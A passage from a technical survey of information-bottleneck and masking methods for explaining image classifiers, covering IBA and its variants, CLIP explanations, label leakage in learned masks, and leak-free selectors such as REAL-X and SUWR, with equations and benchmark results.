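I(R;Z) = E[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) ] − KL( P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) ),

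where E is the average over images. The last term is never negative, so the first term can only be too high. They use that first term as the information cost L_I and minimise

L = L_CE + β · L_I,

where L_CE is the usual classification loss. Neighbouring activations are not really independent, so the same information can be counted several times, but this too only raises the estimate. The variational bound is the same as the one Alemi and colleagues use to train a classifier. Here the classifier is finished and only the mask changes.

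### One activation in numbers

For a given R, Z is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. Let d be the distance of the activation from its mean, in standard deviations. The cost in nats is then

−ln(1 − λ) + ½ · [(1 − λ)² + λ²d²] − ½.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. If λ = 0.5, so that signal and noise have equal weight, and an activation is two standard deviations above its mean, the terms are 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5, or about 0.82 nats (1.18 bits).

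An activation exactly at its mean contributes less information, 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.32 nats, or about 0.46 bits. Z then has the same centre as pure noise but only half the spread, because half of the noise has gone. Anyone who knows Z can therefore tell that the activation was probably not far from average. The contribution is zero only at λ = 0, when the two distributions coincide.

The same example shows how loose the bound is. If the activation itself is Gaussian, d² averages 1, and the bound at λ = 0.5 averages 0.64 bits. The true mutual information in this case is 0.5 bits. The bound is 0.14 bits too high because Z, being half signal and half independent noise, has only half the variance of Q. This also means that the noise does not quite keep the later layers' input in its usual range. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the mean and variance of Z need not match those of R.

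### Fitting the mask to one image

In the main version of IBA, the mask belongs to a single image. For ResNet-50 the noise goes in after the third block of layers, and for VGG-16 after the layer conv4_1. The procedure is:

1. Run the network up to that layer and store the feature map R.
2. Set λ to 0.993 everywhere, so that almost everything passes.
3. Make ten copies of R, add different noise to each, and run the rest of the network on all ten.
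4. Change λ by one step of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to lower the average loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until ten steps are complete.
6. Compute the cost of every activation, add up the costs over all channels at each position, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

So the network processes 100 noisy copies per image, far fewer than the thousands that RISE needs, although each also requires a backward pass. The map assigns each position a value in bits. In one picture of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to none.

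L_I sums a penalty over all k activations in the feature map, so Schulz and colleagues write β as a multiple of 1/k. Their preferred value, 10/k, makes βL_I ten times the average penalty per activation. At 100/k, the mask also discards evidence the network needs, and accuracy falls to 43% on ResNet-50.

At 10/k, accuracy rises to 98.4%, compared with 76.0% for the unmodified network. The search uses the correct label and can add noise to whatever counts against it. For an image that the network originally got wrong, the map therefore shows which evidence would have been enough for the right answer, but not why the network gave the wrong one. To explain the mistake, one would have to run the search with the predicted label.

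A faster version uses a small readout network to predict λ. The network collects feature maps from several depths of the classifier, resizes them to match and passes them through three layers of 1 × 1 convolutions. After training once on the ImageNet training set, it needs no search for a new image. Its masks are less well fitted, and accuracy falls to 66.0% at β = 10/k. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the version that fits each image separately.

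### What zero bits guarantee

The estimate can only be too high, so if an area scores zero bits, the later layers received only noise from it. If they still gave the right label, the area is not necessary for that label. This guarantee covers all the zero areas together, since the mask hides them at the same time. Occlusion provides a weaker guarantee. In the four-part photograph, it gives zero to both the front and the wheels, although the prediction fails when both are hidden, whereas IBA cannot give zero to both and keep the label.

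Schulz and colleagues note that, despite this guarantee, the network may still use information from the area when no noise is added. In the same photograph, the mask with the lowest loss keeps either the front or the wheels and gives the other zero bits, yet the network may respond to both when both are visible. The same problem arises in a picture with several objects of the same class, because one of them can be enough for the classification. A score of zero therefore does not show that a classifier never uses, for example, a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray.

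A further limit is that the guarantee strictly applies to cells of the feature map, not to pixels in the enlarged picture the reader sees. At conv4_1 in VGG-16, neighbouring cells lie 8 pixels apart, but each cell depends on a square of 60 × 60 pixels. When noise replaces one cell, the pixels under its centre therefore still affect the cells around it.

### The grid artefact and the blur

Without further precautions, the fitted mask shows a regular grid unrelated to the picture. The grid comes from layers that skip positions. For example, a convolution with a 1 × 1 filter and a stride of 2 reads only every second cell in each direction, or one cell in four. Filling the other three with noise doesn't affect that layer's output, so the search soon produces a mask that does this. Pooling layers, which condense small groups of cells into one, can have a similar effect.

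Schulz and colleagues remove the grid by blurring the mask with a Gaussian during the search. Each value of λ then depends on its neighbours, so the mask cannot switch off individual cells. Blurring only the finished map would look similar, but the search could still exploit the gaps. The blur also averages the gradients over neighbouring cells. Its standard deviation is one cell in the main experiments.

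The grid reflects the network's wiring, which is the same for every photograph, although the cells it marks as unnecessary may really be unnecessary. It resembles the evenly spaced pixel masks that Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested. The blur smooths the mask but does not tie it to objects in the image.

### Tests against ten other methods

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with the other methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 using three measures: image degradation, overlap with annotated boxes, and a correlation called Sensitivity-n. They also checked whether the maps change when the network's weights are randomised. In the degradation test, they divided the image into tiles of 8 × 8 or 14 × 14 pixels and replaced them one by one with a constant value, once starting with the most important tile and once with the least important. If the map is good, the class probability should fall quickly in the first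 case and slowly in the second, so the score is the area between the two curves. The box test measures localisation as the share of the n highest-rated pixels that lie inside the annotated box, where n is the number of pixels in the box. It used 11,849 images in which the box covers less than a third of the picture.

| Method | ResNet-50, 8 × 8 | ResNet-50, 14 × 14 | VGG-16, 8 × 8 | VGG-16, 14 × 14 | ResNet-50, box | VGG-16, box |
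|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Occlusion, 14 × 14 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, fitted per image | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, readout network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

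IBA fitted per image was best in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, it came just behind Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a method that alters the rules for computing gradients. IBA's large gains were in the box test, where it beat the best rival by 0.152 on both networks. In the degradation test on ResNet-50, IBA and Guided Grad-CAM scored almost the same. Schulz and colleagues also chose IBA's settings by the degradation score, while the other methods ran with their inventors' suggested settings. That gives IBA some advantage in the four degradation comparisons, so the evidence that it localises better is stronger than the evidence that it is more faithful.

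Another test, which does bear on faithfulness, replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether its explanations change, as they should. Randomising only the last layer reduced the similarity between old and new IBA maps by about 0.4, on an index where identical maps score 1. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed little even when a large part of the network was random, which casts doubt on its contribution to Guided Grad-CAM's good results.

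### Moving the noise to the pixels

In a late layer, activations are close enough to Gaussian for the estimate to work, but the map is coarse and has to be enlarged. An early layer gives a finer map, but the estimate is much too high. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the effect in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, using VGG-16 and a photograph of a broom. As they moved IBA towards the first layer, the overestimate made it remove more and more information, until the broom itself disappeared from the map.

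Their method, InputIBA, combines a late layer with a mask on the pixels:

1. Run ordinary IBA at conv4_1 to find which deep features the prediction needs.
2. Look for a pixel mask λ_G that produces the same distribution of features at that layer when noise replaces the hidden pixels. A generator proposes masks, and a second network learns to tell the resulting features from those of step 1.
3. Fit a final pixel mask Λ for 60 steps, with a new price for each pixel that depends on λ_G.

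The information penalty is smaller where the deep features already depend on the pixel. For a value again two standard deviations from the mean and a mask of 0.5, the penalty is 1.18 bits if λ_G is 0, the same as in IBA. It falls to 0.12 bits if λ_G is 0.8 and to zero if λ_G is 1.

This makes a fine mask practical, but it weakens the theoretical guarantee. In IBA, Q is the same for every image, so the information estimate can never be too low. In InputIBA, the reference distribution depends on the image, so a pixel can be fully visible even when its estimate is zero bits. An estimate of zero therefore no longer guarantees that a pixel is unnecessary.

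Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the map's weight lies inside the annotated box, over a range of thresholds. On 1,000 ImageNet images, InputIBA scored 0.476, extremal perturbations 0.421, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. Guided Backpropagation also scored 0.421, which shows that fine-grained, well-placed maps score well on this measure whether or not they are faithful.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which deletes the highest-rated pixels from all the images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the pixels mattered, the new classifier should do badly. For Guided Backpropagation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. InputIBA and IBA did far better, but Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations were slightly ahead of both. InputIBA matched those two methods after the team smoothed its maps, so the maps' finer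 detail did not help in this test. An explanation for VGG-16 takes 24 seconds per image on a fast graphics card.

Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2025, put the noise on the pixels without going through a deep layer. They borrow the noise formula of diffusion models, the networks that generate pictures by removing noise step by step:

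z = √s · x + √(1 − s) · ε.

Here, s is the share of signal at each pixel. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so mixing in the noise does not shrink the variance as it does in IBA. A network predicts the noise level for each pixel, and training minimizes the classification loss plus β times the average logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. This logarithmic term replaces the KL term and does not require assuming that pixels are Gaussian.

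To turn noise levels into information, Chen and colleagues use a result from communication theory. The information that a noisy copy carries about the original is

I = ½ ∫ mmse(γ′) dγ′, from 0 to γ,

where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio and mmse is the smallest average squared error with which anyone could reconstruct the original at that ratio. The idea is that a pixel which a good denoiser can guess from its surroundings adds little information, while one it keeps getting wrong adds a lot. They train a second network as the denoiser and add up its errors. In their formula for the final map, however, the integral runs over the logarithm of γ and starts at zero, where signal and noise are equally strong. It therefore leaves out what the pixel reveals at weaker signals, and the map does not give the full amount of information.

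The main result is a very small region. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Chen and colleagues pasted colour values into an image of pure noise, in order of importance, until VGG-16 made its prediction with 90% confidence:

| Method | Share of colour values needed | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Share of those values on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2.5% | 0.854 | 51.1% |
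| InputIBA | 13.2% | 0.841 | 46.8% |
| IBA | 16.5% | 0.774 | 48.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.5% | 0.156 | 7.9% |

The last column comes from FSS-1000, a set of photographs with exact object outlines. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, needed practically the whole picture. This result reflects VGG-16 as much as the map, since the network evidently cannot handle noise scattered over a photograph. The test suits the method of Chen and colleagues, which searches for its mask on such noisy images. InputIBA also adds noise to pixels, so that comparison is fairer, and the gap is still more than fivefold. But 2.5% of individual colour values can be scattered across the image rather than form a region. On the other two measures, the lead over InputIBA is small.

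InputIBA and the diffusion method both avoid enlarging a feature map. That step is questionable on vision transformers because tokens deep in the network no longer represent only their own patches. Hong and colleagues presented CoIBA, a version of IBA for vision transformers, at CVPR 2025.

### Captions instead of labels

IBA needs a class label, but some widely used networks have no fixed classes. CLIP, for example, is trained to map an image and its caption to nearby embeddings. M2IB, published by Wang, Rudner and Wilson in 2023, adapts IBA to such networks by replacing the class score with the similarity between the image and caption embeddings. It can show which parts of the image fit the caption and which words fit the image.

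Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, find several faults that M2IB shares with IBA. Two runs can give different maps because of the random noise, and the choice of β also changes the explanation. Because the KL divergence is never negative, the map cannot mark a region as evidence against the caption. In a picture of a dog and a cat, M2IB highlighted the cat's face for the text about the dog.

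The paper's own method, NIB, multiplies all the features in one layer by a single number, λ, and lowers λ from 1 to 0 so that the bottleneck closes evenly. At each stage, it records how strongly each feature affects the image's similarity to the caption. A feature's score is the sum of these effects over the whole range, and it can be negative. The scores of all the features add up to the total loss of similarity. The method has no randomness because the noise shrinks to zero, and it has no β because it does not weigh two terms against each other.

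Without noise, the method retains little of the information bottleneck. It uses the Integrated Gradients formula on hidden features, with zero as the starting point. Its scores measure changes in similarity, not information in bits, and a score of zero does not guarantee that a region is unnecessary.

Zhu and colleagues tested NIB on CLIP by keeping only the high-scoring parts of the image or the text and measuring how far the match fell. Lower is better:

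| Dataset | Image, NIB / M2IB | Text, NIB / M2IB |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 0.94 / 1.12 | 0.27 / 1.71 |
| ImageNet | 0.90 / 1.16 | 0.42 / 2.60 |
| Flickr8k | 1.45 / 1.47 | 0.46 / 2.08 |

NIB is much better for text, but its gain for images is modest and almost nil on Flickr8k. It is also two to three times as fast as M2IB. NIB removes β, but its results still depend on which layer the user chooses. On ImageNet, moving from the ninth layer to the third improved the image score from 0.90 to 0.69 but worsened the text score from 0.42 to 2.37.

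All these methods assume that the caption fits the picture, but in data from the web it often doesn't. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, argue that because the bottleneck objective rewards any link between image and text, the map then highlights something even when the two are unrelated. They therefore estimate a variance for each image–text pair. A high variance suggests that the pair is unreliable, so it weakens the part of the loss that rewards a match and strengthens the noise that replaces hidden features. Another term in the loss keeps the variance from growing until every pair counts as unreliable.

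They tested this on RefCOCO, where annotators have marked the object that each caption refers to. Every image received one correct caption and two altered ones. One altered version reflects selective description of the scene, and the other contains deliberate changes. The score is the overlap between the map and the marked object as a percentage of the area they cover together:

| Caption | TIB | M2IB | NIB |
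|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.3 | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| Selective | 14.2 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Changed | 11.8 | 8.7 | 7.1 |

TIB scores highest throughout, and its lead over M2IB grows from 2.1 points with correct captions to 3.1 with changed ones. High scores in the last row are harder to interpret. If a caption no longer describes the object, a map that fades out might be a better explanation than one that still highlights the object, and Huang and colleagues present fading out as the aim for complete mismatches. The overlaps are low for every method, even with correct captions.

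Better evidence for the idea comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues inverted the variance, so that reliable pairs counted as unreliable and vice versa. They measured how often the selected region matched the caption better than the whole image did. Inverting the variance lowered this score by 3.4 points for correct captions and by 8.4 for changed ones, so the variance estimate does contain information about which captions to trust. Results on other data are mixed. On the text side of Conceptual Captions, M2IB lost less of the match than TIB (0.90 against 1.10), and on RefCOCO images NIB was slightly ahead of TIB on the same measure.

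## Boolean masks trained with a bottleneck, and masks that reveal the label

IBA and its successors explain a finished classifier. Zhmoginov and colleagues use the bottleneck objective to train a new classifier, one that only ever receives masked images. A selector gives every pixel a probability ρ of staying visible, a random draw turns each probability into 0 or 1, and the classifier predicts the label from what remains. With X for the image, X_M for the masked image and Y for the label, training minimises

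β · I(X_M;X) − I(X_M;Y).

The classifier receives each visible pixel as its colour plus a 1, and each hidden pixel as two zeros. It can therefore distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one, and it receives the complete shape of the mask along with the visible pixels.

### The price of a masked image

The information that the masked image carries about the original is a difference of two entropies, where entropy H is the uncertainty in a quantity:

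I(X_M;X) = H(X_M) − H(X_M|X).

The second term is easy to compute. For a given image, only the random draws are uncertain, so the term is a sum over pixels. A pixel with ρ = 0.5 adds 1 bit, one with ρ = 0.9 adds 0.47 bits, and one that is always kept or always removed adds 0 bits.

Zhmoginov and colleagues set an upper bound on the first term with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that condenses the masked image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from that list. The loss increases when the reconstruction gets the visible area or its colours wrong, and when the list departs from a simple reference distribution. The parameter σ sets the weight of colour errors relative to mask errors.

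The autoencoder can reproduce a large area of even sky from a few numbers, but it needs many more for fine detail, even when that detail is the evidence for the label.

Because the mask is sensitive to β, Zhmoginov and colleagues used two workarounds. One stops the autoencoder's gradients from reaching the selector once the cost falls below a threshold. The other adjusts β during training to keep the cost within a range. With both, the user chooses a target cost instead of β. The targets were 12 for handwritten digits with added rectangles, 25 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for photographs of house numbers, and there is no rule for deriving them from the data.

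### Sampling a mask that gradient descent can change

A random draw gives gradient descent nothing to work with. If the selector raises ρ from 0.70 to 0.71, the drawn value usually stays the same and occasionally jumps from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-softmax trick, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) describe in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, separates the randomness from the probability. For one pixel, it works as follows:

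1. Draw two random numbers u between 0 and 1, one for "keep" and one for "drop", and turn each into g = −log(−log u).
2. Add log ρ to the first result and log(1 − ρ) to the second.
3. Take the option with the larger sum. This gives "keep" with a probability of exactly ρ.
4. During training, replace that hard choice with m = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ)), where d is the first sum minus the second and τ is a setting called the temperature.

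Suppose ρ is 0.7, which adds 0.85 towards keeping the pixel, and the random numbers add 0.5 towards dropping it. Then d is 0.35, so the hard choice is to keep the pixel. The smooth value m is 0.59 at a temperature of 1 and 0.97 at a temperature of 0.1. Because the random numbers are fixed for this draw, m changes smoothly with ρ and so has a gradient.

At low temperatures the mask is almost Boolean, but the gradients vary widely from draw to draw. Higher temperatures make the gradients steadier, but m then lies well between 0 and 1, so part of every pixel gets through, which Boolean masks are supposed to prevent. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also propose a variant that rounds m to 0 or 1 in the forward pass and uses the smooth value only for the gradient. When they trained an autoencoder with 200 binary variables, the rounded version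 had a higher loss (111.5) than the smooth one (105.0).

### Tests with a known answer

Zhmoginov and colleagues first tested the method on a classifier that had to detect a plain rectangle, which they had added to half of the pictures in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The masks hid nearly everything except the area around the rectangle, and accuracy was about 98% and 99%. In another test, each picture contained two or four digits, and the smallest one determined the label. The masks usually isolated the smallest digit, and accuracy was 95% with two digits and 90% with four. In some runs, however, accuracy on new pictures was 10 or 20 points lower than on the training set.

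When a picture had no rectangle, the mask usually hid all of it, which seems right because there was nothing to show. As a result, the amount of visible area was almost enough to determine the label without any colour information.

### Labels in the shape of the mask

The objective allows the selector to exploit this kind of deliberately planted shortcut in any two-class task. The selector can hide every pixel in pictures of class one and leave a few arbitrary pixels visible in pictures of class two, preferably from a dull area that adds little to the information penalty. The classifier then learns that an empty mask means class one and a non-empty mask means class two. This solution scores very well on the objective, because the label term is at its maximum and the information penalty is close to zero. But the visible pixels explain nothing, because the selector has already classified the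 picture and encoded the result in the mask, which is called label leakage.

Zhmoginov and colleagues produced masks that reveal the label in an experiment with the digits 0 to 4. They added four solid rectangles, or anchors, to every picture. A mask can show or hide each anchor, which gives 16 combinations, more than enough to encode the five labels. The trained masks showed anchors and often hid the digit entirely, yet the classifier was right about 99% of the time. The team then uncovered one more rectangle, placed at random, in each mask. Accuracy dropped to about 33% for some digits, although the classifier now received more of the picture.

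Part of that drop could come from the unfamiliar masks. After further training on enlarged masks, the classifier's accuracy on the worst digit recovered to 70.3%. Some of the code may have remained, or the added rectangles may have happened to uncover enough of the digit.

### Why enlarging the mask weakens the code

The remedy is to make these enlargements part of training from the start. The information cost still applies to the original mask M, but the classifier receives a randomly enlarged mask M′:

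β · I(X_M;X) − I(X_M′;Y).

Enlarging a mask doesn't remove real evidence. If the original mask shows the locomotive, the enlarged one does too, and the classifier can ignore the rest. But a code depends on what stays hidden, so revealing more can destroy it. Suppose the arbitrary pixels in the two-class code are always in the top left corner, and the random rectangle reveals that corner in half of the pictures. In those pictures, the corner is visible for both classes, so the code carries no information. In the other half, the code still works. A code that carried 1 bit then carries half a bit on average, while a view of the locomotive remains as informative as before.

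In the anchor experiment, enlarging the masks during training made them move to the digits, and average accuracy with enlarged masks stayed above 93% for every digit. Enlargement makes codes less useful to the selector but doesn't rule them out. In the two-class example, half the code remains, and a code repeated all over the picture could survive any single rectangle. The argument assumes that the random enlargements are large and varied enough to disturb any code the selector might find.

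Zhmoginov and colleagues also suggest limiting how much of the picture the selector uses to set each mask value. If that area is about the size of the relevant feature, the selector can't easily recognise the whole picture and encode the result in the mask. In the rectangle tests, each mask value depended on about 40% of the picture for MNIST and nearly all of it for CIFAR-10. The MNIST masks fitted the rectangles better, and the visible area revealed the label less clearly. This is weak evidence because the datasets also differ. The approach also requires knowing the size of the feature in advance.

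A third proposal changes the objective to I(X_M;Y|M), which rewards only the information about the label that the visible pixels add to the mask. This term is zero if the mask alone reveals the label. On the anchor pictures, the new objective produced masks over the digits that were almost independent of the label, with 94% accuracy. It failed on the pictures with planted rectangles. A mask that shows the rectangle when there is one, and nothing otherwise, reveals the label and so earns no reward. The selector instead left the edges of the picture visible and varied the density of visible pixels in the centre just enough for the classifier to infer the label from the average of the visible pixels, with close to 100% accuracy.

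### Stripes and negative space

The only test on real photographs was counting the digits in SVHN, a set of house numbers from street views. At moderate target costs, the visible area peaked around the digits, but at lower ones the masks often consisted of alternating visible and hidden lines, horizontal or vertical. Unlike a code, these stripes reduce the cost while letting the classifier recognise the picture through the gaps, as it can through the evenly spaced pixel masks of Vandenhirtz and Vogt. The prediction rests on visible pixels, but the explanation doesn't single out any part of the photograph. Enlarging the mask would not obviously prevent this, since it adds nothing to the cost of stripes and makes the picture even easier to recognise.

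At still lower targets, the masks hid the digits and showed the area around them. Digits have many sharp edges, which take a lot of information to encode, particularly because autoencoders of this type tend to produce smooth reconstructions. The surrounding wall takes little information, and the shape of the gap still indicates how many digits it contains. Masks for one-digit numbers were almost fully visible, and masks for four-digit numbers were mostly hidden. Zhmoginov and colleagues could predict the number of digits from the average mask value alone with 59% accuracy, only 3 points below the trained classifier. After they added random enlargement to the training, nearly all masks concentrated on the digits.

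### REAL-X: a classifier trained on random masks

A code in the masks works only if the classifier learns it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) therefore prevents the classifier from learning anything from the selector's masks. The paper addresses methods that train the selector and classifier together without a bottleneck. These include L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), which aims to select the k features that share the most information with the label, and INVASE, which penalizes each feature it keeps.

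Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution for such a system with a sparsity penalty keeps at most one feature. The position of one visible pixel in an MNIST image can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Coarser units hardly prevent this encoding, since a 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of squares, so two visible squares are enough to encode the thousand classes of ImageNet.

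REAL-X trains the two networks on different masks:

1. The classifier learns to predict the label from images in which each feature is visible with probability one half, whatever the image shows.
2. The selector learns to choose features that give the correct label a high probability under this classifier, minus a penalty for each feature kept.
3. The results of the second step never change the classifier.

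In random masks, the position of the visible pixels has no connection with the label, so the classifier has no code to learn. Jethani and colleagues use a second classifier of the same kind, EVAL-X, to test masks from any method. They chose the sparsest setting of each method that stayed within 5% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on whole images, which was 97.8% on MNIST:

| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
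|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Joint training, otherwise like REAL-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's masks almost certainly reveal the label, since one pixel cannot identify a digit and EVAL-X does about as well as a guess. The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, because those systems share an optimisation procedure but differ in how the classifier learns. However, EVAL-X is trained the same way as the classifier inside REAL-X, so the test favours REAL-X. Retraining a classifier on each method's own masks, as in ROAR, would be no fairer, because the classifier could again learn to read the label from the masks. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection to retrained evaluators.

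Jethani and colleagues also used chest X-rays of enlarged and normal hearts. Under EVAL-X, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for the jointly trained version of REAL-X, both close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible areas were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. REAL-X's masks followed the margins of the heart, which radiologists use themselves. The ranking therefore shows that the regions were medically sensible, but not that the classifier relied on them. Vandenhirtz and Vogt later compared REAL-X with P2P on natural photographs.

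The guarantee assumes that the classifier has learned the correct probabilities for every possible set of visible features. An MNIST picture has 2⁷⁸⁴ such sets, and training covers them very unevenly. When each pixel is shown independently with probability one half, the number of visible pixels averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. REAL-X is meant to produce much sparser masks, but a mask that shows 5% of the picture, or 39 pixels, lies 25 standard deviations below this average, so training practically never includes one.

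### The choice itself carries information

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a photograph has two patches. The first shows rails with probability one half, and the second independently shows a road with probability one half. The label is "level crossing" if both are present, but the selector can keep only one patch.

If the selector always keeps the rails patch, the classifier is certain when the rails are missing and otherwise gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The correct label gets an average probability of 0.75. Suppose instead that the selector examines both patches and keeps an empty one whenever it can. Under joint training, the classifier learns that visible rails always mean a crossing, and the average rises to 1. The REAL-X classifier doesn't learn this and still gives a crossing 0.5 when rails are visible. But the selector now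 keeps an empty patch for all three kinds of picture without a crossing, so the average is ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 0.5 = 0.875. This is more than one fixed patch can provide, because the selector's choice adds information from the hidden patch.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, turn this observation into a definition. A selector has no label leakage if

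p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

for every set S of visible features with values x_S. For visible rails in the example, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1. Feature leakage is the same kind of difference in the probabilities of the hidden features. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both if and only if the probability of choosing a set depends on nothing but the values inside that set.

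They tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary features, small enough to compute the best combinations of accuracy and sparsity possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, another feature selection method, all did better than these combinations, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the formula for the label uses all ten. So random masks prevent the classifier from learning a code, but a selection can still leak the label.

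The same gap affects EVAL-X as a test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of film reviews from words typical of the label a classifier had already predicted, without examining how the classifier used those words. EVAL-X failed to flag these explanations at lengths from 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone with access to the evaluator could do even better by searching a review for a single token that makes the evaluator return the desired label.

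### Selectors that see only what they have chosen

Oosterhuis and colleagues meet their own condition with SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), which starts with a fully hidden image. At every step, the selector receives only the features uncovered so far and either stops or uncovers more. It cannot hide a feature again, so its decisions never depend on a value that stays hidden. For the level crossing, SUWR would uncover the rails patch first, stop if that patch is empty and uncover the road patch otherwise. It would always be right and would uncover 1.5 patches on average.

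Unlike the argument for REAL-X, this guarantee does not depend on how well either network has learned. It requires only that the selector follow the sequential procedure and have no other access to the hidden features. The selector must make its first choice before seeing any of the image, so every image starts with the same patch or with a random draw from the same distribution. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that choosing without seeing the input is unavoidable if all combinations of feature values can occur and only one feature may stay visible. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their procedure covers every leak-free selector in that setting.

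The image tests used single pixels on MNIST and 3 × 3-pixel patches on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of visible pixels or patches. It also beat a method that shows the same positions in every image, although on MNIST the advantage was marginal beyond 30 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, six patches chosen by SUWR gave better accuracy than ten fixed ones. REAL-X did worse than the fixed positions on both datasets, which Oosterhuis and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting and the noise in its training.

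These pictures suit a blind start because the object is always in the middle and about the same size. In a street scene, a small traffic sign can be anywhere, and a selector that can't see the whole image first might have to uncover much of the road before finding it. Preventing leakage also doesn't make every visible patch meaningful to a person. For example, SUWR recognised one bag from three patches on its edges and an empty patch above it.

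The definition is also strict enough to exclude the masks that Zhmoginov and colleagues obtained for planted rectangles, because hiding the whole picture reveals that there is no rectangle. A leak-free selector could establish that there is none only by uncovering the places where one might be. The leaking mask is more convenient for someone who wants to know where the rectangle is, but it cannot show that the classifier itself checked the rest of the picture, because the selector did the checking.

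### Replacing what the mask drops

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to joint training and try to hide the mask from the classifier. They mix each feature with a randomly drawn value, in the proportion set by the mask, instead of blacking it out. They argue that if the mixture has the same distribution as real data, the classifier cannot distinguish replacements from original values, so the mask cannot encode the label. Their guarantee requires a Boolean mask and replacements drawn from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. In a photograph, this would mean filling each gap with content that fits its surroundings.

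The argument also requires that the choice of features not depend on the hidden values, a condition the proof leaves out. The level crossing shows why. The patches are independent, so a fitting replacement for the hidden one is a coin toss between empty and full. If the selector again keeps an empty patch whenever there is one, pictures with both rails and a road make up an eighth of what the classifier receives, instead of a quarter, and all of them come from real crossings. A classifier trained on these pictures can give the correct label an average probability of 0.875, the same as with REAL-X and still above 0.75. When Ellinson and colleagues discuss another way of drawing replacements, they note that the selection depends on the data, but the same objection applies to their main argument.

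In practice, the method departs from the ideal construction in two ways. First, the masks are continuous, and a feature counts as selected if its mask value exceeds 0.5, so a feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unimportant even though 40% of its value still reaches the classifier. Second, each feature's replacement is drawn from that feature's values in the training data, independently of the other features. Ellinson and colleagues reply that the classifier could exploit the second simplification only by learning how features normally occur together and then detecting exceptions.

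Their experiments on tabular data support this. In one set of tests, the sign of an eleventh feature determined which of the other ten mattered. Hide&Seek marked the eleventh feature as important in essentially all cases, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. Its rate stayed above 99% when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. REAL-X scored perfectly when the features were uncorrelated, so this test does not detect the kind of leakage that Oosterhuis and colleagues found in REAL-X.

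Photographs are a harder case for separate replacement. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a pixel taken from another picture tends to stand out as a speck, which a convolutional network can easily detect. The only image test of Hide&Seek was telling 3s from 8s in MNIST. Ellinson and colleagues marked the four most important 3 × 3 patches according to each of several methods and compared them by eye. Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left side of the digit, which is sensible because an 8 has arcs there and a 3 has gaps. However, the comparison did not measure whether the classifier could infer the label from the pattern of replacements.

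## Attention masks inside the network

A mask can also act further inside the network, on the feature map of a convolutional network or the tokens of a vision transformer. Researchers usually call this kind of mask spatial attention. It saves computation because the selector can be a small module that reuses features the classifier has already computed. The selection adapts to each image, but the units are still the cells of a grid, often only 7 × 7. These masks are normally part of the classifier and train with it, whereas the post hoc noise bottlenecks of Schulz and colleagues act on a feature map in a network that is already trained.

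### A bottleneck behind the attention map

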